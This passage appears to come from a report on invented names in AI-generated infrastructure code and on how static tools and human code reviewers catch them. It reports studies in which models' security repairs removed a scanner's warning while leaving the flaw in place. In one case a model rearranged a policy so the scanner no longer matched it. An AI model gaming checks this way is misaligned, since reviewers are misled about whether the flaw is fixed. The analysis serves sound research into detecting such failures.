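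In April 2026, Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how well static tools detect invented library features in Python code. They had six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, answer programming tasks from three benchmarks that require libraries. They checked the answers with two widely used tools, Mypy and Pyright, and a third that they built from the libraries' documentation. They also ran the code to identify answers that failed with errors typical of invented library features. The static tools detected 14% to 85% of those failures, depending on the model and the benchmark.

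Some of these detections were luck. The researchers examined 200 failures from each benchmark by hand and recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the code, whether the flag was for the right reason, and whether a better static tool could have found the problem:

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
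| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column shows the estimated ceiling for static analysis, which ranges from 48.5% to 77%. Part of the shortfall comes from ambiguous benchmark tasks, to which the researchers traced more than a third of the apparent fabrications in Odex and BigCodeBench. For instance, a program might fail because the task never specified what type of data it would receive. The ceiling for genuinely invented names is therefore probably higher than these figures.

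The tools also missed fabricated names that a person could have looked up in a minute. One answer used `CountVectorizer`, a real component of a text-analysis library, but passed it an argument it doesn't have, `punctuation_pattern`. The documentation-based checker missed this because it only recognised calls that began with the library's name, and the code had imported the component directly. False alarms were also common. Only 16% of the GPT-4 answers to DS-1000 that Mypy flagged contained any error.

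These percentages don't transfer directly to infrastructure code, where an average over all fabrications would hide differences between kinds. Terraform's complete schema should do much better than the Python ceiling on an argument like the one in fault A. The standard Terraform and Kubernetes checks miss the action in fault B and the annotation in fault C because they don't compare either one against anything.

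Looking up every name in official documentation works better when the documentation is complete. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for Android apps. The tool turns the official Android specification into an index of classes, constants and methods (operations that belong to a class). It then extracts the names from generated code, works out which class each object belongs to, and checks whether that class has the method the code uses.

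That middle step matters because many invented interfaces are real names used in the wrong place. In one example from the paper, a model called `setStreamType` on an object that has no such method, although an older Android class does. A search for the name alone would have found it and missed the error. Fault A, a database argument placed on a bucket, is the same kind of error.

The researchers had two open models update 51 pieces of code that used outdated Android functions, then labelled the fabrications by hand. Everything the tool flagged was a fabrication. It caught 73% of one model's fabrications and 90% of the other's, and did better than an AI model given the same task. Most of the fabrications it missed were real method names with the wrong kind of input, or methods that Android itself is supposed to call. These results are preliminary because the sample is small and Android's specification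 is unusually tidy.

The same approach could expose faults B and C. AWS publishes its permission actions, and Access Analyzer already performs the comparison. A team would have to build the index of annotations from the documentation for the controllers it runs. Both lookups can confirm that a name exists in the right place, but not that the setting works as described in the pull request.

### When a stranger registers the invented name

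If a deployment script tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the script usually stops. But if a stranger has registered the name, as Lanyado did with `huggingface-cli`, the installation succeeds and the stranger's code runs.

A check that a name exists is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit the list of accepted names. Only a Terraform provider's developers can add an argument to its schema, but almost anyone can add a package to a public registry.

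A safer check uses a list that outsiders can't change, such as the packages and versions the team has already approved. The documentation-based checker of Miranda-Pena and colleagues similarly accepted only packages installed in the test environment, so it would have rejected a new name even after someone registered it in the public registry. This protection fails if an agent installs the package before running the checker, because the package will then be on the list.

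### Repairs that satisfy the checks and keep the flaw

Code that uses only real names can pass every check and still not do what its author claims. Security repairs provide the best evidence of this in Terraform, because a repair comes with a clear claim that the flaw is gone.

In June 2026, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas tested AI-generated repairs in *TerraProbe*, using 68 Terraform modules from public projects and 28 that each contained one deliberately inserted flaw. Checkov, a scanner that searches infrastructure code for insecure settings, had raised a warning about each module. The researchers gave a model the file and the warning and allowed it one attempt at a minimal fix. They then checked whether the warning had disappeared and whether the code passed Terraform's validation and plan. Where they could obtain a plan, they compared it with the plan from before the repair, and people judged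 whether the flaw was really gone.

For the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the 96 repairs fared as follows:

| Check | Repairs that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The targeted warning disappeared | 80 | 83.3% |
| `terraform validate` succeeded | 87 | 90.6% |
| Terraform produced a valid plan | 38 | 39.6% |
| Plans before and after could be compared | 37 | 38.5% |

The low figure for valid plans is due more to the test setup than to the model. The researchers used made-up login details and no live cloud account, and many of the public modules needed components that the test environment couldn't load. The modules with an inserted flaw were self-contained, and 85.7% of them produced a plan.

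People then judged the 37 repairs that had reached the last step. All 23 repairs of inserted flaws were sound. Of the 14 repairs to public modules, ten had removed the warning but left the flaw in place, which is the paper's figure of 71.4%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 88%.

The figure is less reliable than the interval suggests because nine of the ten bad repairs involved the same Checkov rule, making them closer to one repeated mistake than to ten independent failures. According to the paper, the rule checks for permission policies that apply to every resource, and the model rearranged the policy so that Checkov no longer detected the pattern. However, Checkov's public index appears to use that rule number for a check on network traffic logs, so it is uncertain what the nine repairs did.

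When the researchers supplied some of the missing components, another 31 repairs to public modules reached the last step. Of these, 28 were sound, three failed to remove the warning, and none hid the flaw. Across both groups, ten of 45 repairs (22%) were bad. This is probably a fairer estimate for public modules, though it still depends heavily on one rule.

The models were also old by the time of the study. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, left the flaw in place in nine and eight of their 14 cases, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025. The study is good evidence that a repair can pass all the automatic checks while the flaw remains, but it doesn't establish how often current models produce such repairs.

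*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) found a related problem in somewhat newer models. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick on repairing 70 insecure Terraform and Kubernetes files. Every repair parsed correctly, but with a single attempt only 32% to 50% removed the targeted warning without causing new ones. When the models received the scanner's results and could try again up to twice, 68% to 92% did.

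In one case, Sonnet was supposed to encrypt a server's disks but instead changed `associate_public_ip_address` from true to false, so the server would no longer get a public internet address. The argument is real and the change looks like a security improvement, but it left the disks unencrypted. A reviewer who knew only that the pull request fixed "the security warning" might well have approved it. Checkov exposed the mistake because it still reported the original warning.

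Chauhan counted syntax as correct if Checkov could read the file. An invented argument wouldn't prevent that, so the perfect score doesn't show that every name was real. The final check also used Checkov, whose messages had guided the retries, so a repair that hid a flaw from the scanner would have counted as a success.

### The first check that exposes each fabrication

The table shows what happens when a team runs `terraform validate`, produces a Terraform plan and sends its manifests with kubectl's default settings. The results include optional checks only where the table names them.

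| Fabrication | First check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Invented Terraform resource type, block or argument (fault A) | Schema validation |
| Invented Kubernetes field | Schema validation under `strict`; under `warn`, only a warning |
| Invented Kubernetes annotation (fault C) | None, unless someone tests the promised behaviour |
| Invented Helm value | Helm's schema check, if the chart has a schema that forbids extra names; otherwise none |
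| Invented action in a rule that allows something | Access Analyzer, if the pipeline runs it; otherwise running behaviour, when access fails |
| Invented action in a rule that forbids something (fault B) | Access Analyzer, if the pipeline runs it; otherwise only an attempt at the forbidden act |
| Invented command option in a startup script | Running behaviour, when the server executes the script |
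| Invented package that nobody has registered | Installation |
| Invented package that a stranger has registered | A list of approved packages, if the team keeps one; otherwise none |
| Fabricated feature in a comment or description (fault D) | None, unless someone tests the promised behaviour |

With those default settings, Terraform stops fault A before anyone reviews the change. Faults B, C and D pass every automatic check, so only the shop's reviewer can catch them, by reading the change before it goes live.

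## What human reviewers detect, and how familiarity changes it

Research on code review gives some idea of how likely a person is to notice the three faults left in the shop's pull request: the invented permission action, the invented annotation and the false failover claim. Nearly all of this research concerns ordinary program code, and far more studies count what reviewers say than what they miss.

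### What reviewers mostly find

Code reviewers mostly find problems that make code harder to maintain, such as uninformative names, missing comments or code in the wrong place. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 759 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 23 reviews by students. About three quarters concerned maintainability. Functional defects, which could make the program fail, made up about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students. The rest were false alarms.

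The definition of a defect partly explains this split. The researchers counted anything the review team agreed was a departure from good quality, so a badly placed blank line counted as much as a crash. The programmers had also tested their code before the review, which would have removed many functional errors.

Two kinds of functional defect in this study resemble the faults in the shop's pull request. An interface defect is a mistake in how code uses another component, such as a library or a database. The ones reviewers found, mostly at the company, were missing or incorrect function calls and parameters. These defects were probably misuses of real functions, because the code was in C, C++ and Java, where a call to a nonexistent function normally stops the program from being built, much as `terraform validate` stops fault A.

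A support defect is an error in a supporting system, a library or their configuration, such as the wrong version of a library. The reviewers reported none, but the researchers had not planted any, so the code may have contained none. Mäntylä and Lassenius explain the result by saying that a reviewer is very unlikely to detect a support defect by reading code. If so, that would be a problem for reviewing infrastructure code, which is largely configuration.

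Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers sorted 570 comments from real reviews, only 14% were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logic and five were about security.

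Most of these defects were simple, including unusual cases the author had forgotten and errors in common configuration values. A reviewer may therefore catch a wrong value in a familiar setting, such as a backup period of zero days. An unfamiliar setting that doesn't exist may be harder to catch, because the reviewer has no correct value to compare it with.

### Why comment counts give no detection rate

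The detection rate is the number of defects reviewers find divided by the number present. Studies of review comments supply only the first number. If each of the 78 comments about defects at Microsoft identified a different defect, the detection rate would be 78% if the code contained 100 defects and 10% if it contained 780. The comments don't show how many it contained. The 14% figure is the share of comments that were about defects, so it would fall if the same reviewers found the same defects but also complained more about formatting.

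Another approach is to count defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, did this for three large open-source projects, using the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They estimated that parts of the software with little participation in reviews had up to five additional defects, after allowing for size, complexity and other factors. Parts where many changes had skipped review had up to two additional defects, although this relationship was significant in only two of the four releases. These correlations suggest that review helps, but teams that review carefully may also have fewer defects for other reasons.

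Counting later problems works poorly for names that a system silently accepts. Nobody would report Fault B until someone deleted archived orders. If nobody did so within six months, a study like this would count the change as free of defects.

In some experiments, researchers put a known flaw in code, give the code to reviewers and count how many report it. They can calculate the detection rate for that flaw because they know exactly how many reviewers had the chance to find it. These experiments are less realistic than ordinary review, since the reviewers are usually volunteers working on unfamiliar code with nothing at stake.

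### What experiments with known flaws found

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The researchers told participants that the study was about code review but did not mention security.

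Each participant's code contained one of two security flaws, assigned at random. The first, SQL injection, is well known to many programmers. It occurs when a program pastes a user's text into a database command, which lets an attacker change the command through what they type. In the second, the program accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. Everyone's code also contained an ordinary logic error that appeared only in an unusual case.

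| Planted defect | Participants who had it | Found in the first review | Found after a warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |
| Ordinary logic error | 146 | 76 (52%) | 0 | 70 |

Participants were thus about three times as likely to find the SQL injection as the unchecked quantity. (The paper reports seven times, but that figure compares odds, and its text gives 18% for the unchecked quantity where its counts give 21%.) Both flaws came from trusting user input, and the changed lines contained everything needed to detect either one. SQL injection was easier to find because it has a recognisable appearance. Participants who found it mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Those who found the unchecked quantity mostly credited a habit of checking inputs.

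After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what or where, and let those who had missed it look again. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked quantity did. Some participants who never found the quantity flaw had mistaken the logic error for the security flaw. A reviewer who finds one problem in the shop's pull request might likewise think the review is done. In the first review, however, finding the logic error did not significantly affect whether participants found the security flaw.

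Years of professional experience did not significantly predict success. People who reviewed code more often did better, and so did those who actively thought about security when writing their own code.

An earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite also found security reviewers fairly ineffective. None of the 30 developers hired to review a small web application found all seven of its known vulnerabilities. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may be a greater willingness to report problems. When reviewers are looking for invented names, a false alarm does little harm because it takes only the time to look up a name that turns out to be real.

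None of these percentages estimates how often reviewers would find fault B. The invented action `s3:DeleteObjects` doesn't look suspicious, which makes it more like the unchecked quantity than the SQL injection. It is harder to catch than either in one respect, because the changed lines don't show which actions AWS accepts. But a reviewer can find that out by checking the right page, and no such page existed for the unchecked quantity. Reviewers who only read the code would therefore probably find fault B less often than the 21% rate for the unchecked quantity, and reviewers who look the name up would do much better.

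Detection rates may also be lower in real reviews than in the experiment. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped or skimmed the review and required at least one remark from each participant. An organisation can't exclude its inattentive reviewers, though its reviewers know their own systems, whereas the volunteers were unfamiliar with the system they reviewed.

### Knowing a name or looking it up

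Careful reading alone won't expose a well-formed invented name, so a reviewer has to know the interface exactly or decide to look the name up. A simple formula shows how the two combine:

P(catch) = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *l* × *s*

Here *k* is the chance that the reviewer already knows the name is false, *l* is the chance that a reviewer who doesn't know will look it up, and *s* is the chance that the lookup gives the right answer. Nobody has measured these values for infrastructure code, so the numbers here are only illustrative. With *k* at 10%, *l* at 20% and *s* at 90%, the reviewer catches the name 26% of the time. Doubling *k* to 20% raises this to 34%, while doubling *l* to 40% raises it to 42%, so the decision to look matters more when few reviewers already know the name is false.

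Even among experienced engineers, *k* is likely to be low, because never having seen a name is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. An engineer who has configured hundreds of S3 buckets can be sure that `force_destroy` is real, but may conclude that the fabricated `deletion_protection` is a setting that AWS or the provider's developers added recently. This is a reasonable conclusion, since providers do add settings, but it leads the engineer to approve the code. To be sure that a name is fabricated, a reviewer has to know the whole list of valid names and know that the list is current.

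The value of *s* can fall short of 100% because a hasty lookup may confirm a false name. Someone who searches the web for "S3 DeleteObjects" will find the real operation and may take it for the permission. Each of the remaining faults requires a particular piece of knowledge or a particular page:

| Fault | Knowledge that would expose it | Where a lookup would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| B, invented action | Batch deletion requires the permission `s3:DeleteObject` | AWS's list of S3 actions |
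| C, invented annotation | The web firewall needs a different annotation, on an Ingress | Documentation for the controller that the cluster runs |
| D, false failover claim | Failover requires `multi_az = true` | The database resource's documentation, together with the whole block of code |

For fault D, the reviewer has to ask which setting provides the failover mentioned in the description before there is anything to look up.

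### Whether experience with the code helps

Programmers believe that familiarity makes a large difference. In the Microsoft survey by Bacchelli and Bird, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback. They described that feedback as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. Some interviewees admitted that they look only for obvious bugs in code outside their own area. Respondents thought that finding defects required more understanding of the change than any other purpose of review.

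Measurements of review comments partly support these beliefs. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird analysed 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. They trained a program to identify useful comments from signals such as whether the code's author then changed the code nearby. The share of useful comments rose sharply during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off. According to RDEL's *What makes a code review useful?*, a newsletter article about the study, 74% of comments were useful when the reviewer had worked on the file before, compared with 60% when the file was new to them.

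Turzo and Bosu, however, found no significant association between a review's usefulness and the reviewer's experience writing or reviewing the files in question. Reviewers with more coding experience did give more useful reviews. Bosu had also worked on the Microsoft study, but the two studies covered different projects and used different methods, so both results may be right for their own projects. Together, they leave it rather uncertain whether prior contact with a file helps a reviewer.

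Usefulness is also a poor measure of detection. Most comments in the Microsoft study were not about functional defects, and a suggestion to rename a variable could count as useful. If a reviewer approved fault B without commenting, the miss would not lower the reviewer's score, because only comments were classified. A gap of 14 percentage points in useful comments could therefore accompany a much larger gap in detection rates or no gap at all.

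These studies measured experience with a file, a team or programming in general, but catching faults B and C in infrastructure code requires knowledge of an outside provider's interface. A reviewer can have one without the other. An engineer who has maintained the shop's Terraform files for years knows what the archive is for, which applications use it and what would happen if it disappeared, but may have written only a few permission rules and not know which S3 actions exist. A newly hired AWS specialist might spot the false action at once but not know that the archive matters.

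Experience with the shop's own system helps more with fault D. Someone who runs the order database probably knows that it has no standby copy and would expect adding one to take more than a single line about backups. They might notice the omission without checking any documentation.

But familiarity can also change what a person reads. Bacchelli and Bird found that programmers who owned the files often went directly to the code without reading the change's description, while those new to the files relied on the description to understand the change. For fault D, this suggests that the database's owner, who knows enough to see that the failover claim is false, may never read it, while a newcomer would read it but may not know to check `multi_az`. This is an inference from their reading habits, because the study did not test whether reviewers compared descriptions with code.

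### Whether knowing the naming style can mislead

Familiarity with a provider could even make some invented names harder to notice. No study appears to have tested this conjecture, but the shop's pull request shows how it might happen. An engineer who knows that AWS usually names permissions after operations would expect `s3:DeleteObjects` to exist. Someone new to AWS would have no such expectation, so they might look it up.

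The same could be true of fault C, whose name resembles those of real load balancer annotations. The model may well have modelled the name on them. If so, the pattern that led to the error would also reassure the reviewer, whose judgement would not be an independent check.

An invented name can also differ from a real one by a single letter, as the invented `s3:DeleteObjects` does from the real `s3:DeleteObject`. A reviewer who knows the real action well may mistake the invented name for it.

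Deep expertise should have the opposite effect. An engineer who has spent a day working out why `s3:DeleteObjects` grants nothing will probably remember the exception. If the conjecture is correct, the people most at risk would be regular users who know the pattern but not its exceptions. Researchers could test this by planting invented names, some that follow a provider's style and some that break it, and comparing how often beginners, regular users and specialists report each kind. If knowing the style misleads reviewers, regular users should report fewer of the names that follow it than beginners do.

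Details other than a name's form might also discourage a reader from checking. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested how models respond to requests that involve nonexistent software. When asked how to use a made-up package called `@secure-io/sanitize`, MiniMax-M3 attributed it to Microsoft, gave an install command and described its options. The paper argues that this attribution "removes the reader's reason to check the registry". That is plausible, especially as MiniMax-M3 had the lowest fabrication rate in the study and so might have earned some trust. But the study didn't test readers, so it doesn't show how many would have skipped the check.

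### The missing experiment, and three practitioners' ratings

Nobody seems to have published a planted-defect experiment with nonexistent interfaces. The detection section of *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mainly describes automatic detectors and benchmarks, along with a survey of practitioners. A planted-defect experiment of this kind would not be difficult. It would need a set of realistic infrastructure changes, some with invented names in known places, and reviewers who could use documentation as they would at work.

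*Compared to What?* (Shaw, August 2026), a benchmark study, compared the security of AI-generated infrastructure code with that of 634 templates written by people. Three cloud-security practitioners independently rated a sample of the task descriptions given to the models, such as a request for a private storage bucket, and were asked to flag hallucinations. They did not rate the code that the models wrote, so their ratings don't directly measure how well reviewers find invented names in it.

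Shaw reports how far the practitioners agreed, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement between pairs of raters and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.266 for the hallucination flag. The practitioners agreed somewhat more on whether a scenario was realistic (0.391), but little more than chance would produce on whether it involved a meaningful security decision (0.059).

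A kappa of 0.266 can result from very different rates of agreement. If the practitioners flagged half of the scenarios, chance agreement would be 50% and actual agreement about 63%. If they flagged only a tenth, chance agreement would be 82% and actual agreement about 87%, because they would mostly agree that nothing was wrong.

In either case, agreement doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose three reviewers check 100 names, ten of which are invented, and all three flag the same ten real names as false. Their kappa is 1 and their detection rate is zero. This could easily happen if they share a mistaken idea of how AWS names its actions. Disagreement is slightly more informative, because if two reviewers answer a factual question differently, at least one is wrong. But kappa doesn't show which, and measuring accuracy requires an independent answer key, such as the provider's schema.

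Shaw also compared an AI judge with the practitioners' consensus and found that they agreed on hallucinations 94.4% of the time (kappa = 0.640). Shaw concludes that such judges are usable for checking facts. However, the comparison treated the consensus as correct, so any error that the practitioners and the judge shared counted as a success.

The sample also seems to have been very small. The reported figures fit exactly if there were 18 scenarios and the practitioners flagged one and the judge two, or the reverse (a multiple of 18 would also fit). If so, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the practitioners on 16 or 17 of the 18 scenarios (89% or 94%). The result is therefore weak evidence about AI judges and provides no detection rate for people.

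### What it costs to look up every name

A reviewer could avoid the uncertainties about knowledge and intuition by looking up every external name, meaning every name that a provider or tool defines and the team doesn't. Suppose that a change contains 120 such names and that each lookup takes one minute, which is an assumption and not a measurement:

120 names × 1 minute = 120 minutes = 2 hours

At three minutes per name, which may be realistic for annotations whose documentation is spread across several controllers, checking the same change would take six hours. Bosu and colleagues cite a survey in which developers spent about six hours a week preparing code for review and reviewing other people's code. Even at one minute per name, checking this one change would take two hours, about a third of that weekly time.

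The shop's pull request has roughly 30 names in under 40 lines, counting resource types, arguments, manifest fields and the values that Kubernetes defines. A change with 120 names could be only about four times that size.

Few reviewers will spend two hours confirming names that are nearly all real, and checking a few at random doesn't help much. If one of the 120 names is invented and a reviewer looks up 12 at random, they have a 10% chance of finding it. In practice, reviewers look up the names that seem odd to them, which works for invented names that look wrong but not for plausible ones like `s3:DeleteObjects`.

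The search takes much less time when the reviewer knows which names the tools have already compared with a schema. Terraform and Kubernetes check almost all of the 30 or so names in the shop's pull request. The main exceptions are the permission action and the annotation, which are both false. Looking up those two would take about two minutes at the assumed rate. The reviewer would still have to compare the failover claim with the database block, because even the full two-hour search would not reveal fault D.

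## How review speed, change size and file order affect detection

A reviewer can easily look up two names in a pull request of under 40 lines. But a coding agent can just as easily produce 1,500 lines, and the reviewer then has to read for hours, read quickly or skip parts. Many teams limit how much code one person should review at a time. The best-known limits come from a single-team study at Cisco Systems that ended in 2006, and the evidence for them is weaker than their reputation suggests.

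### Where the 400-line limit comes from

SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, followed 50 developers at Cisco who worked on a teleconferencing product. For ten months they used SmartBear's tool to review every change before adding it to the shared code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which is SmartBear's own summary, reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. SmartBear concluded that people should review no more than 200 lines at a time, with 400 as the absolute maximum, read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

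The limits on size and speed rest on "defect density", the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density fell sharply when a change exceeded 200 lines, and SmartBear took this to mean that reviewers were missing more. But density depends on two things:

defects found per line = defects present per line × detection rate

Large changes often include moved or renamed code, which contains few new defects. Suppose reviewers always find 80% of defects. In a 100-line change with five defects, they find four, or 40 per 1,000 lines. In a 1,000-line change that is mostly moved code and has ten defects, they find eight, or 8 per 1,000 lines. The number of defects found per 1,000 lines is four fifths lower in the larger change, even though reviewers found the same share of the defects.

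The figures on speed have a similar problem. Conley's blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, which quotes the full study at length, reports that defect density was below average in 87% of the reviews faster than 450 lines an hour. Some of those reviewers were probably hurrying and missing defects. However, reviewers chose their own pace, and people read simple code faster. Simple code also tends to have fewer defects, so a fast review with few findings may have been a good one.

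SmartBear also defined defects broadly. It didn't fully trust the records in its tool, so it read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted every code change that would not have happened without the review, which would include a better variable name. By this definition, reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, and they found none in 61% of the reviews.

The limit on session length has a different origin, which AgileConnection describes as mainly arithmetic, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour. O'Reilly's book chapter *A Developer Does a Little Code Review* bases the limit on research published by Dunsmore in 2000. People in that research found about one defect every ten minutes for roughly the first hour, and then the rate dropped suddenly. They may have been tired, or they may have already found all the defects they were able to find.

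### The claim that reviews find 70% to 90% of defects

According to SmartBear's current advice page, *Best Practices for Code Review*, a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70% to 90% of the defects. The page gives no source for this figure and ends by offering a free trial of the company's review tool.

The Cisco study cannot be the basis for the 70% to 90% figure, because it counted only the defects that reviewers found, not those they missed. Without a better source, the figure is best ignored.

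The 400-line limit has nevertheless become standard teaching. Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review* lists it among the "rigid numerical limits" of human code comprehension and cites a 2025 study of 212,687 pull requests in support. In that study, 66% to 75% of the defects that reviewers detected were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. This is again a share of detected defects, and it would be high if most of the reviewed code came in pull requests of that size, however many defects the reviewers missed.

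One Cisco result is directly relevant to AI-written changes. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added comments to guide the reviewer through the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. SmartBear suggested that authors might have corrected their own mistakes while explaining the code, or that the explanations might have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. After reading a sample of these reviews, SmartBear chose the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the comments or asked about other parts of the code. Conley found the second more believable and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines, which the study didn't report.

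Even if SmartBear was right about Cisco's developers, an agent's explanations may not help in the same way. A developer who has to explain a setting may check it and discover that it doesn't exist, but an agent that has invented a setting can explain it fluently without checking, leaving the reviewer with a comment that is reassuring but wrong.

### Reading speed when later defects count too

Better evidence on speed comes from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers record the defects in their own programs at every stage. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by comparing the defects a developer found in review with those found later.

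Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of these records, covering 371 and 246 programs. Developers who reviewed their code at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects. Design reviews at the recommended pace found nearly two thirds. Speed still mattered after the researchers adjusted for developers' ability, which makes it less likely that slower reviewers found more only because they were better programmers.

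*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later analysis of records from the same kind of course, similarly reports that design reviews caught 53% of the defects that developers had introduced while designing. So careful reviewers, some reading at less than half the speed that SmartBear permits, found between half and two thirds of the recorded defects.

These developers were reviewing their own work, which they understood better than a reviewer understands an agent's. The rates are also probably too high, because the total omits defects that nobody discovered. Fault B, the invented permission action, could easily be such a defect.

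### What splitting a change improved

Reviewers often ask developers to split large changes. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of splitting with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The participants reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files of a small Java game. The change gave one enemy new behaviour and reorganised code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received both parts in one pull request, and the other half received two pull requests, one for each part. The researchers had planted three defects in the code.

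| Outcome | One combined pull request | Two separate pull requests | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 | No |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | No |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | No |

Each group had 14 people, who each had three defects to find, giving 42 possible detections per group. Participants made about 48% of these detections with the combined change and 40% with separate pull requests. Only one person found the third defect. Both groups understood the purpose of the change equally well, although those with separate pull requests thought the work was better organised.

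So splitting reduced false alarms but had no clear effect on anything else. For invented names this is a minor benefit, since false alarms do little harm. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on detection. And 100 lines is well within even SmartBear's limits, so splitting a change of 1,500 lines might help more.

### Defects spread over several places

People use working memory to hold information while they process it, such as the beginning of a sentence while they read its end. A larger code change may overload a reviewer's working memory. In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) tested this idea on changes to a text editor.

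Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, first reviewed a change of 31 lines, then two larger ones of 233 and 490 lines in random order. The three changes contained 22 defects, most of which the researchers had planted. Six were "delocalized", meaning that a reviewer had to combine information from several parts of the code to find them. In one example, an operation for moving a column expected the old position followed by the new one, but the line that called it gave the new position first.

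Baum and colleagues also gave 45 of the participants a memory test that involved remembering letters while doing arithmetic. People with higher scores found more of the delocalized defects, but the association was only moderate, and there was almost no association for the other defects. The researchers conclude that people with average abilities can still review code well.

Participants found swapped values like these significantly more often in the small change than in a larger one. This is much stronger evidence than the Cisco figures because the researchers knew which defects were present. However, everyone reviewed the small change first, when they were freshest, and the whole experiment took a median of 84 minutes, so tiredness may account for part of the difference. The larger changes were also more complex, and the experiment can't separate the effects of complexity and length.

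### Whether the last file gets less attention

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically. Bacchelli (2022) reported in a talk that reviewers began with the first file listed in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one on the list. A file's name can therefore affect when a reviewer reads it. For example, if the shop keeps its Terraform code in a `terraform` folder and the manifest with fault C, the invented firewall annotation, in a `kubernetes` folder, the manifest comes first. Renaming the `kubernetes` folder to `website` would put the manifest last.

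Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether file order affects detection. They gave 106 participants, most of them software developers, a Java change with five files of similar length. The first and last files each contained a planted defect, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

One defect was in a shop's discount rules. According to a comment in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing `break`, the instruction that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the shipping cost for the United Kingdom and then also applied the surcharge for all remaining countries.

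| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount error was statistically significant. The paper describes it as 64% lower odds. Odds are the number of people who found the error divided by the number who didn't, and they fell from 34/22 (1.55) to 18/32 (0.56). The chance of finding the error fell by less, about two fifths, from 61% to 36%.

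Participants also kept the first file on screen longer than the last, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. About three quarters of them believed that a defect's position had not affected whether they found it, so reviewers who spend less time on the last file may not realize it.

It is unclear why file order affected detection of the discount error but had no detectable effect for the missing `break`. A missing `break` is a well-known, recognisable mistake, whereas finding the discount error required comparing a written claim with the code below it. Perhaps tired or hurried readers still notice familiar mistakes but stop making such comparisons. If so, order would also matter for fault D, the false claim that the database has automatic failover, because finding it requires the same kind of comparison. This is a guess, though, because there was only one defect of each kind.

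### Whether smaller changes are safer

In September 2026, a much larger study complicated the advice to keep changes small. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects, all of which changed at least two files. (They cite the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues as showing that a bug in the first file was 64% more likely to be found, but the 64% refers to odds and to only one of the two bugs.)

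The researchers had no list of the bugs in these projects, so they inferred missed bugs from later commits (saved sets of changes). If the next pull request to change a file included a commit that altered the file and had a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error" in its message, they assumed that the earlier review had missed a bug in that file.

| Number of files in the pull request | Share of files with a presumed bug |
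|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | more than 60% |
| 10 | 35.1% |
| More than 20 | more than 59% |

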